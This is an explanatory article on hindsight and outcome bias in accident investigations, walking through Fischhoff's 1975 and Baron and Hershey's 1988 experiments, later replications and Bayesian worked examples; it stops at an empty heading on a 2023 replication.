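# Hindsight and outcome bias in accident investigations

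## What hindsight bias and outcome bias are

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are errors people make when they judge a past event knowing how it ended. Hindsight bias makes the ending seem more likely, or easier to foresee, than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse than it was because of what happened next. Both matter for accident investigation because investigators always start with what psychologists call outcome knowledge, meaning they know how things turned out.

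In an invented example, a tank at a chemical plant explodes and kills four people. Investigators find a maintenance note in the plant's files, written five months before the explosion, in which a technician said that a relief valve was sticking and asked for a new one. The plant's rules required an answer within thirty days, but nobody answered. The investigators give the note a page to itself in their report, and newspapers print a photograph of it.

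The technician's note may have been one of several hundred like it written at the plant that year, and plants that did not explode may have left just as many unanswered. Leaving the note unanswered was certainly a lapse, meaning that it broke a rule but did no serious harm at the time. Determining whether it was also a warning sign, meaning something that raised the probability of the explosion, requires numbers that the photograph does not supply.

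### The estimate and the verdict

Hindsight bias changes people's estimates of how probable an event was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, defines it as the belief that an event is more predictable once people know of it than it was before. Suppose an investigator reading a plant's files in the spring would have put the chance of an explosion at 3%. In the autumn, after an explosion, the investigator reads the same files, puts the chance at 15%, and sincerely thinks that a competent manager would have said so too. The first estimate is a foresight judgement, made without knowing the outcome, and the second is a hindsight judgement. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that began the experimental work, coined the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable.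 In his first experiment, reporting an outcome raised the probability that readers gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Research on hindsight bias has dealt with missed warnings from the start. In *Hindsight bias*, the introduction to one part of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. The study traced how people came to blame the Navy's commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack. Fischhoff's 1975 paper quotes Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

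Outcome bias can change how people judge a decision even when the probability of the outcome stays the same. To isolate this effect, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave participants all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the odds. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants are told the 8% figure whether the patient lives or dies, and the patient's death doesn't make the choice any less sensible. Participants still rated such decisions 0.70 points lower on a seven-point scale when they ended badly.

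Outcome bias could affect the plant inquiry even if everyone on it accepted that the chance of an explosion, given what the manager knew, was 3%. They would show the bias by calling the manager reckless when they would have called the same decision defensible if the valve had held.

Baron and Hershey described the two effects as two ways of reaching the same verdict on a decision. Knowing about a bad outcome can make that outcome seem to have been more probable, which makes the decision look worse, or it can make the decision look worse directly. Both may well happen in the same inquiry. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants and found evidence for the first route. A harmful outcome raised the perceived probability of harm, which led participants to judge the person responsible more harshly. But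 perceived probability probably does not explain the whole effect. Pezzo (2018), in a conference poster, tested three candidate explanations of outcome bias and found that none was solely or even mostly responsible.

Some psychologists do not distinguish between the two biases. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, list outcome bias among the "aliases" of hindsight bias, because people in all these experiments fail to set aside privileged information. This grouping is reasonable in psychology but unhelpful in an accident inquiry, where the two errors need different corrections. Better statistics about valves can correct an inflated estimate of the risk, but they do not help when investigators already have the right estimate and condemn the manager anyway.

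### The components of hindsight bias

*How many hindsight biases are there?* (Blank, Nestler and colleagues, 2008) divides hindsight bias into distorted memory, impressions of necessity and impressions of foreseeability. Most later authors write "inevitability" instead of "necessity". Roese and Vohs sum up the three, in order, as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

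A shift supervisor who told a colleague in the spring that the valve was fine, but now remembers having worried about it, has a distorted memory. Only people who made an earlier judgement can make this error, so researchers test for it by collecting predictions before an event and asking people to recall them afterwards. The investigators made no earlier prediction, but they are at risk of the other two components of hindsight bias. They may write that a sticking valve and a hot summer made the explosion certain, or that anyone in the manager's position could have foreseen it. The second claim matters more for blame, because a charge of negligence depends on what a person could reasonably have known.

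Researchers disagree about how closely the components of hindsight bias are related. In three studies of political elections, Blank and colleagues found that memory distortions and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes went in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs prefer a hierarchy in which a belief in foreseeability includes a belief in inevitability, which in turn includes distorted memory, though they concede that the evidence for it is sparse. If Blank and colleagues are right, a dated email that proves what the supervisor thought in the spring will correct the supervisor's memory without changing anyone's sense of what was foreseeable.

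A person's stake in the event matters too. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who were in control of a situation tend to claim afterwards that they could never have foreseen the bad result, which spares them blame, while bystanders claim they knew it would happen. If so, the plant manager and the newspaper reader misjudge the same note in opposite directions, and a compromise between their views would not be a reliable way to find the truth.

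Roese and Vohs describe several processes that produce hindsight bias. Learning an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. People then build a causal story, and the better the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. If the story comes easily, they mistake that ease for certainty.

An experiment by Yopchick and Kim, described by Bernstein and colleagues, shows that hindsight bias depends on how well the evidence fits the outcome. Participants read about a fictional battle and estimated what chances someone who didn't know the result would give each side. They showed hindsight bias when they had learned who won and that the winners had better troop discipline, but not when the only other fact they had learned was irrelevant, such as that the winners had begun by marching west. When the better-disciplined side lost, the effect reversed, and participants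 thought that someone who didn't know the result would have favoured the loser. In an accident investigation, evidence that seems to explain the failure, such as a note about the valve that failed, is therefore the kind most likely to produce the bias.

A counterfactual statement, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, can reduce or increase hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs, merely imagining that things could have ended differently tends to reduce it. A statement such as "If they had replaced the valve, four people would be alive" tends to increase it, because it gives a satisfying cause as well as a different ending.

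### What a lapse can predict

The value of the note depends on two things. One is the base rate, which is how often disasters happen in the whole group of organisations before anyone looks at their files. The other is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the lapse occurs before disasters with how often it occurs where no disaster follows:

likelihood ratio = P(lapse | disaster) ÷ P(lapse | no disaster)

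Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, joins the two. It is simplest in odds, where a 2% chance becomes odds of 2 to 98:

odds after learning of the lapse = odds before × likelihood ratio

The following figures are illustrative and come from no survey. Over some period, disaster strikes 2% of organisations. Of those it strikes, 90% had left maintenance notes unanswered. Of those that stay safe, 60% had done the same. Among 10,000 organisations the counts are:

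| | Lapse | No lapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No disaster | 5,880 | 3,920 | 9,800 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5. Odds of 2 to 98 become 3 to 98, and the risk rises from 2% to about 3%. The table gives the same result, with disasters at 180 of the 6,060 organisations that had the lapse. The lapse preceded nine in ten disasters, but if an official closed every organisation that had it, about 97 in 100 of those closed would not have had a disaster.

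The lapse is still associated with higher risk. Of the 3,940 organisations without it, 20 met disaster, about 0.5%, so an organisation with unanswered notes ran nearly six times the risk of one without. But finding the lapse barely changes the estimate of an organisation's risk, because the lapse is so common. A clean record is more informative because it is rarer among these organisations, and it is fairly reassuring.

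Now let a reader who knows about the explosion misjudge one figure. Neglected notes look so damning that the reader supposes only 10% of safe organisations have them. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9, the odds become 18 to 98, and the risk appears to be about 15.5%. If a plant ought to shut down for inspection whenever its risk passes 5%, that single slip turns a defensible decision to keep running into an indefensible one. (That hindsight works through this figure in particular is an assumption of the example. Fischhoff's experiments measured the final probability, and did not ask how common people thought a lapse was among organisations that stayed safe.)

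A reader who studies only organisations that had disasters can also arrive at the wrong figure, even with unbiased judgement. This sampling error is called selection on the outcome. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that when investigators start from an unusual consequence and look back for its antecedents, the link between them appears stronger than it does when they predict the consequence from the antecedents. It appears stronger still when they can search among many possible antecedents.

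### When a changed estimate is justified

Some upward revisions after a disaster are justified. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is perfectly rational. First, people who judge a case later rarely have all the evidence that the people on the spot had. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the fact that the tank exploded is some reason to think that the manager's full evidence pointed to an explosion. Second, even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion. Hedden imagines an analyst studying data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember which of two formulas to use. One gives exposed people a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives them a 0.1% chance. On hearing that an exposed person got the cancer, the analyst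 should favour the first formula.

The argument applies to the plant. If the investigators cannot tell whether the files supported a risk of 1% or 15%, and think the two equally likely, their average estimate is 8% before they consider the explosion. An explosion was fifteen times as probable if the risk was 15% as if it was 1%, so taking it into account by Bayes' rule raises their average to about 14%, without any bias.

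The argument justifies a larger shift when investigators knew less beforehand. Baron and Hershey give the example of someone who draws a red card, which is informative if the deck's composition was unknown but not if the deck was ordinary, complete and shuffled. An investigator who has the counts for 10,000 organisations is close to the second case, so one more explosion should hardly change the 3% figure. Hedden himself grants that people may shift further than the evidence warrants, or for bad reasons such as self-esteem. Strictly, hindsight bias is only the part of the shift that the evidence does not justify. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, a reply to Hedden, argues that the relevant empirical research in psychology often recognises the principles he relies on.

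That makes the bias hard to diagnose in a single case. Bernstein and colleagues open their chapter with the Italian scientists who met in L'Aquila in March 2009 and concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake. An earthquake then killed some 300 people, and in 2012 the scientists received six-year sentences for manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted them in 2014. Bernstein and colleagues think the trial court probably overestimated what the group could have known. They may be right, but one verdict has no comparison group, because no second court heard the same evidence without knowing about the earthquake.

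Experiments can test how large the distortion is, who is subject to it and what reduces it. The results are less consistent than the fame of the effect suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. Roese and Vohs cite one meta-analysis in which expertise was associated with less hindsight bias and a later, larger one that found no relation. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, report that warning people about the bias has had only limited success, and that more effective methods, such as making people reason through other possible outcomes, usually take a great deal of effort.

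## Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on knowing how things turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on hindsight bias as part of his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Historians had long complained that the past looks inevitable to the people who write about it, but nobody can rerun a war to find out how likely its outcome was. Fischhoff gave different people the same facts with different endings and tested whether the ending changed how they interpreted the facts.

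### The war in Nepal

In Experiment 1, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage, from a history book, described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, where enemies ran away. British troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The passage stopped before the end of the war.

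Fischhoff offered four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. He randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage and so made foresight judgements. Each of the other four read the same passage plus a sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened. The British did win, so three of those four groups read a false ending. Every student then gave each ending a probability "in the light of the information appearing in the passage", with the four adding up to 100%.

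Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while students who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. The Gurkhas' chance was 21.3% among students not told the outcome and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Students also rated each of the two kinds of stalemate about 15 points more likely when they had read that it happened.

Fischhoff gave the war passage to two sets of students, one English-speaking and one Hebrew-speaking. He also used an account of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, again with two sets of students, and two case histories of people in therapy. The six versions of the experiment had four endings each, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not. Twenty-two of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The differences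 ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

The rises varied a good deal around the average. To save space, Fischhoff printed the figures for only four of the six versions, saying that the others followed a similar pattern. The sixteen rises he printed average 13.5 points, so the eight he left out must average only about 5.4. Those eight came from different readers of the same war and riot passages, which suggests that the size of the effect depends quite heavily on the reader.

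Fischhoff also expressed the results as likelihood ratios, which differ from the ratio that shows what a lapse can predict. He turned the average estimates into odds, then divided the odds from students who had read an ending by the odds from students who had not. For the British victory, odds of about 0.51 became odds of about 1.34, a ratio of 2.6. Over the 24 comparisons, the ratio ran from 1.2 to 3.5, with a mean of 1.96, so learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. Doubling the odds turns a 34% chance into about 50%, and a 3% chance into about 6%. The imaginary plant investigator whose estimate went from 3% to 15% would have multiplied the odds by 5.7, more than any group in the experiment did.

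Real investigators might still shift that far, because the ratio was higher for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand, and disasters are usually unlikely. But the least likely ending in the experiment had a foresight estimate of 6.3%, so applying the pattern to a one-in-a-thousand explosion is a guess.

Creeping determinism rarely led students to see an outcome as inevitable. Only 2.1% of those who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%, and nearly 30% rated it no more likely than the foresight group did on average.

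### Which facts seemed to matter

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant or important each of the twelve facts in the war passage was in determining the outcome. Of the judgements in the experiments, these ratings are the closest to a judgement about warning signs. An investigator who picks one maintenance note out of a plant's files after an explosion is in effect rating its relevance while knowing the outcome.

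The figures below are the average ratings that Hebrew-speaking students gave to five of the facts.

| Fact in the passage | No ending given | After a reported British victory | After a reported Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gurkhas were only some 12,000 strong | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |
| The campaign began in 1814 and was not glorious | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| In the mountains it was hard even to find the enemy | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
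| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| Attempts to stop the raids by exchanging land had failed | 4.22 | 5.28 | 3.55 |

Students who were not told the outcome ranked the small size of the Gurkha force as the most important of the twelve facts and the officers' hard-won caution eleventh. Students who had read that the British won ranked the caution first and the small size of the force near the bottom.

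In all six versions of the experiment, knowing the ending changed which facts the students thought important. It did not generally make the facts seem more important. The average rating over all twelve facts was 4.99 with no ending, 4.87 after a British victory and 4.50 after a Gurkha victory, and Fischhoff found only two weak overall effects across the six versions. If investigators behave in the same way, they will not treat everything in a plant's files as a warning, but will pick out two or three documents that a reader before the accident would have passed over and play down others that had seemed more worrying at the time.

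The fact that officers learned caution after "sharp reverses" could help explain a British defeat as easily as a British victory, so nobody would have been puzzled if its rating had gone up after a Gurkha victory instead. Other changes are harder to explain. It isn't obvious why the difficulty of finding the enemy should matter more to people who think the British won, or why the small number of Gurkhas should matter less. Fischhoff claimed only that some of the differences "seem readily interpretable", and even those interpretations come from people who have already seen the numbers.

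The individual average ratings also come from small groups, with eighty students split into five groups of about sixteen. Among dozens of such averages, some will move a point or more by chance. The overall finding that ratings depended on the ending in all six versions deserves more weight than any single average.

### Trying to set the ending aside

An investigator may object that the students made no effort to ignore what they knew. In Experiment 2, Fischhoff asked 80 students to try. Each read all four passages, each with an ending, and was told to answer as they would have without knowing what happened.

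Asking the students to ignore the reported ending made little difference. They still gave it an average of 9.2 points more than the foresight groups had, and the drop from the original 10.8 was small enough to be chance. Thirteen of the sixteen comparisons went in the expected direction. Two of the three exceptions involved the war passage, which Fischhoff could attribute only to sampling error. The instruction also did not return the students' judgments of which facts mattered to what they would have been without the ending. Those who tried to disregard a British victory believed they would have noticed the importance of the officers' caution anyway.

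Experiment 3 came closer to what an inquiry does when it decides what a manager should have known. Ninety-four students, some of whom had read an ending, had to guess how students at other universities who did not know the ending had answered the same questions. In 14 of 16 comparisons, those who had read an ending guessed that the uninformed students gave it a higher probability than those who had not read one guessed, by an average of 8.7 points. Fischhoff thought they worked out what they themselves would have said and assumed that others would say much the same. An investigator who tries to see the plant from the manager's point of view may be doing something similar.

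In all three experiments, different people made the foresight and the hindsight judgements. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth followed the same people over time. In early 1972, just before President Nixon travelled to China and then to the Soviet Union, they asked people to estimate the chances of events such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates and said which events they believed had happened.

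Participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened, and lower probabilities to events they thought had not. Too many of the events they had originally called extremely unlikely or impossible did occur, but they remembered giving almost none of those events such low probabilities. Someone who keeps no written record of their forecasts could go through many such episodes without finding a reason to doubt their foresight.

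### Why it might happen

Fischhoff preferred an explanation he called assimilation. When people learn an outcome, they immediately try to combine it with everything else they know about the event into a coherent whole, which changes what the other facts mean to them. Trying to ignore the outcome afterwards doesn't restore their earlier view, because they still interpret the other facts in light of it. This accounts for the changed relevance ratings and the students' failure in Experiment 2. People may not notice that they have reinterpreted the past if doing so feels effortless.

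Anchoring is a simpler explanation. People estimating the chance of something they know happened may start at 100% and look for reasons to go lower, but they usually don't go low enough. Anchoring would also explain why knowing the outcome raised estimates most for unlikely outcomes, since those estimates had the furthest to fall from 100%. It explains the relevance ratings less well, because a student judging whether bad weather mattered has no 100% to start from.

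The remaining explanation is that people who know the ending can reason backwards from it to its causes. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where a person coming from the entrance could have got lost. Accident investigators nearly always work in this direction because they start from the wreckage. The experiments provide some evidence for this explanation. Students who had read an ending said they relied more on outside knowledge and less on the passage, and in Experiment 3 they gave more reasons for their answers than people who had not read an ending. Fischhoff suggested that people who know what happened know where to look for reasons.

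None of the 1975 experiments tested these explanations against one another. The explanations are also compatible, since someone who traces events backwards from an explosion will probably reinterpret the facts while doing so.

### Replications and meta-analyses

Attempts to repeat the work have had conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran what they describe as a very close replication of Experiment 2 with 890 participants, and found the bias with a mean effect size of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73% of people who don't. The 1975 results look similar. In Experiment 1, slightly over 70% of the students who had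 read an ending gave it a higher probability than the foresight average, which corresponds to a d of a little over 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment on judgements about the future from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). With 608 participants, they found a mean d of 0.40.

In the preprint *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight judgements. An exploratory analysis combining all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. On the same bell-curve reading, the average person who knew the outcome was above only about 55% of those who did not.

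The confidence interval in Seda and colleagues' abstract looks wrong. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and for d it should be roughly centred on the estimate. Their estimate is 0.12, but the printed interval runs from 0.07 to 0.37, with a midpoint of about 0.22. The printed interval also excludes zero, which would mean that the combined analysis did detect a small bias. That could be true even if no single comparison was significant, because combining data makes small effects easier to detect. A misprint seems at least as likely. A lower limit of −0.13 would centre the interval exactly on 0.12, while a missing minus sign would make the limit −0.07 and the midpoint 0.15. With either correction, the interval includes zero. The upper limit of 0.37, if correct, is well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found.

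FORRT's atlas lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but it is probably not independent evidence. The atlas quotes Pinto as reporting no significance "between retrospective and prospective judgments in our sample", and the abstract by Seda and colleagues contains almost the same sentence. Both titles also mention Fischhoff's study and depressive symptoms. If the two reports describe the same Brazilian sample, which nobody seems to have confirmed, the record is one successful replication and only one failure.

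Chen and colleagues and Seda and colleagues both repeated Experiment 2, in which people try to ignore the ending. The ratings of the officers' caution come from Experiment 1, so they still depend on those groups of about sixteen students. They are a good illustration of why warnings look so obvious after a disaster, but a fairly weak measurement.

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean d of 0.39, which means that the average person who knows an outcome scores higher than about 65% of those who do not. Eighty-three of the 95 studies were published, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average may be somewhat lower, though it would take a great many missing studies to bring it to zero.

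*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, reports that later researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, and that people in fields from clinical diagnosis to safety engineering have blamed it for practical problems. He reports that warnings have "no discernible effect", a more pessimistic view than that of Blank, Musch and Pohl, and says only that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might do some good.

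### Bias or learning

Fischhoff himself raised the objection in 1975 that people who increase an estimate after hearing the outcome may simply have learned something. Nobody knows the true chance of a British victory in 1814, so the students' estimates can't be marked against a right answer. He imagined a judge who already knew of four wars exactly like this one, of which the Gurkhas had won two. On hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge may properly go above 50%. By simple counting, the new figure would be three in five, or 60%, a rise of about the same size as the average in Experiment 1. The size of the shift therefore can't prove bias. Fischhoff's reply at that point relied mainly on remarks by historians, which suggested to him that people impose inevitability on the evidence instead of inferring it.

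Hedden defends hindsight on the grounds that people can learn from an outcome what the earlier evidence was and how strongly it pointed to that outcome. This defence applies only partly here. The students had the whole passage and had to judge by it, so they could not learn of further evidence from the ending, though they could learn that they had misread the passage. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, makes the related argument that, in trials, a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision.

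The philosopher Kevin Dorst has put the argument in a general form, in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*. Let P(e) be the probability that someone gave to an event e beforehand, and let E stand for that person's best estimate of a quantity. Then

E(P(e) | e) > E(P(e)) exactly when P(e) and the truth of e are positively correlated.

According to the theorem, people who are unsure what they really thought, and who trust their own judgement to be better than random, should raise their estimate of their earlier confidence once they learn that the event happened. People who know exactly what the probability was, as with a fair coin, should not raise it. Dorst adds that the theorem does not justify shifts of every size.

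A rough calculation shows how unsure the students would have to be to justify raising their estimates. Suppose a student thinks the passage might support either of two probabilities for an ending, finds the two equally plausible, and assumes that whichever one it supports is the ending's true chance. Estimates for the four endings add up to 100%, so the average foresight estimate is 25%. To justify a rise of 10.8 points from 25%, the two probabilities would have to be about 9% and 41%. To justify the largest rise, from 33.8% to 57.2%, they would have to be about 6% and 62%. A student with one short paragraph about an unfamiliar war might well be torn between 9% and 41%. It seems less likely that the average student was torn between 6% and 62%, but Experiment 1 alone does not rule it out.

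Most of the endings were false, and the students were wrong to learn from those, but this does not show that they reasoned badly. They had no way of knowing the endings were false, and a person can reason well from a false report.

The study of Nixon's trips is stronger evidence of bias because its question had a right answer. Commenters under *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* object that a forecast is a fixed number once given, so someone asked to recall it should repeat it. Dorst replies that people rarely know exactly what they thought. That is a fair point about opinions, but Fischhoff and Beyth asked about estimates that people had actually given. Someone who has forgotten an estimate can still reasonably use the outcome as a clue to it. If people used the clue well, however, their errors would roughly cancel out over many events, and the figures they remembered for events that happened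 would be right on average. Those figures were consistently too high, so at the very least, people overestimated how well they had predicted what happened.

The guesses in Experiment 3 can also be checked for accuracy, because Fischhoff knew what uninformed students had said in Experiment 1. Looking only at the four true endings removes the deception from the comparison. Students who had read those endings guessed that uninformed students had given them probabilities of 39.4%, 15.0%, 44.4% and 36.6%. The actual figures were 29.4%, 11.3%, 34.4% and 26.9%. All four guesses were too high, by about 8 percentage points on average. Four cases are not many, but they match the overall result. An accident inquiry has to make the same kind of judgment about how a situation looked to people who did not know what was coming. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* concludes from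 a wider survey of the research that ample evidence of bias remains after allowing for legitimate learning.

Learning and hindsight bias can also happen together. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, set out to repeat a 2023 study in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some of the true ones. Participants in the 2023 study later made better estimates for new objects, but they also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been.

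The same distinction applies to the relevance ratings. Fischhoff accepted that a reader might properly learn from news of a Gurkha victory how much the climate had mattered. Likewise, an investigator may be right to think, after the explosion, that the sticking valve mattered more than anyone had realised. But the students in Experiment 2 also believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution without knowing who won, although students who did not know had ranked its relevance eleventh out of twelve.

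## Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiments on judging decisions by their results

The students in Fischhoff's experiments estimated how likely an outcome had been. An accident inquiry usually also has to judge whether the people in charge decided well, and knowing the outcome can distort that judgement even when nobody disputes the odds. Baron and Hershey began their paper with a passage from Antoine Arnauld, who wrote in 1662 that people criticise those who acted as wisely as circumstances allowed but were unlucky. Their five experiments tested whether people do this when they have all the information the decision maker had.

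### The heart-bypass case

In one case from the experiments, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version of the case the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies.

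Students rated the physician's decision from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). A rating of 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good. Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

Baron and Hershey set the risk of death at 8% because pilot tests suggested that this would make the decision look difficult. Without the operation, the man can expect ten more years, in pain. If the higher life expectancy applies to patients who survive surgery, the operation gives him a 92% chance of about fifteen years, for an average of 13.8. That makes it a fairly good bet on years of life alone. Someone could still reasonably refuse to risk dying now, and neither argument depends on how the operation turned out.

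Stating the risk separates outcome bias from hindsight bias. If students had estimated the risk themselves, those who read that the man died might have given a higher estimate and rated the physician lower for that reason. When everyone has the same figure, any remaining difference in the ratings should come from the result itself, provided that people believe the figure.

Kneer and Skoczeń had participants read about a strawberry farmer who spent money on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings instead of on flood barriers. An expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%, but more than half of the participants rated it higher. Those who read about a fatal flood did not rate the chance significantly higher than those who read that the river stayed low, so the expert's figure did bring the two groups' estimates close together. Those who read about the flood still blamed the farmer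 more, with d = 0.38, compared with 0.70 in a similar experiment without the expert. In that story, perhaps half of the flood's effect on blame came from making a flood seem more likely, and the rest came directly from the outcome.

### Twenty students and fifteen decisions

In Experiment 1, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania each rated 15 medical decisions. Fourteen of these formed seven pairs that differed only in the result.

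| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Physician orders a worthless test | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
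| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The average difference was 0.70 points. In the bypass case, students on average rated the physician's decision close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" when the operation succeeded, and as neither better nor worse than its opposite when the patient died. Across all cases, they rated the decision higher after success in 44.3% of the 140 pairs of ratings, lower in 9.3% and the same in 46.4%. The share of equal ratings probably makes the bias look weaker than it was, because many students said they remembered their answer to the matching case and repeated it.

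In the two cases about equally good tests, the correct rating is 0, because on the figures given either test would lead to successful treatment for about 59% of patients. Students' ratings were close to 0 when the treatment worked and more than a point too harsh when it failed. The bypass case has no correct rating, so the results cannot show whether students were too generous after the success or too harsh after the death.

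Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had not taken it into account. Those four rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones by 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71 points, and their average was nearly the same as the whole group's.

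### Skipped tests, gambles and card decks

Experiment 2 tested whether outcomes bias judgment by drawing attention to the arguments they support. A death on the operating table may draw attention to the risk of death as an argument against operating, much as the ending of the Gurkha war changed which facts seemed relevant to Fischhoff's students. Forty-one students rated decisions on a wider scale, from −30 to 30, and also rated the arguments for and against each one. They again gave higher ratings to decisions that ended well, by 3.5 to 5 points. The outcome changed how they weighed the arguments when a physician chose surgery, but not when a patient chose it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Baron and Hershey could not explain this discrepancy, and concluded that attention accounts for only part of the bias.

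The cases about diagnostic tests most resemble an accident inquiry, where investigators often find that someone skipped a check. In one case, a woman has a 5% chance of having cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also come back positive for 20% of women without cancer. Among 1,000 such women, 40 with cancer and 190 without it would test positive, so even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%. The X-ray is costly and carries a risk, and it could not change the treatment.

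Physicians who rightly skipped the X-ray received an average rating of −1.0 when the woman was healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. Physicians who ordered it received 16.8 and 11.2. When Baron and Hershey used the same cases in Experiment 4, the ratings for skipping it were −10.5 and −11.0. The bad result lowered the rating by only 0.5 points, compared with 8.3 before, but students still disapproved of skipping an X-ray that could not have helped.

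Baron and Hershey used gambles in Experiment 3 because students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description said. They told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the outcomes. In one gamble, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four such pairs, the difference averaged 9.9 points.

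Ratings also depended on the result of the option the man turned down. When he took the safe $200, students rated the decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. The average difference for such pairs was 5.0 points. If inquiries work the same way, a manager who shuts a plant for a week to inspect a valve may look foolish when the valve proves sound, even if the shutdown was the right decision.

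In Experiment 4, 29 students also predicted how competent each physician would be in future. Hospital staff carried out the procedures, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey counted a student's ratings only if the student said that results should not affect that kind of rating. These students still rated physicians 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale of competence after good results. Some of those who thought results should count treated luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

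Each of these students had seen the same decision with both results, which might have suggested that the result was supposed to matter. In Experiment 5, 111 members of Baron's class on thinking and decision making each saw only one result. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In some versions, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. A red card suggests that the unknown deck contains many red cards, so switching was a mistake after a win and sensible after a loss.

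Many class members instead judged the other student by the winnings. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the other student choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The other 29 of the 58 who saw these versions did not change their minds. Across the whole experiment, only one person who showed the bias on this measure gave the result as a reason.

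### The 2023 replication

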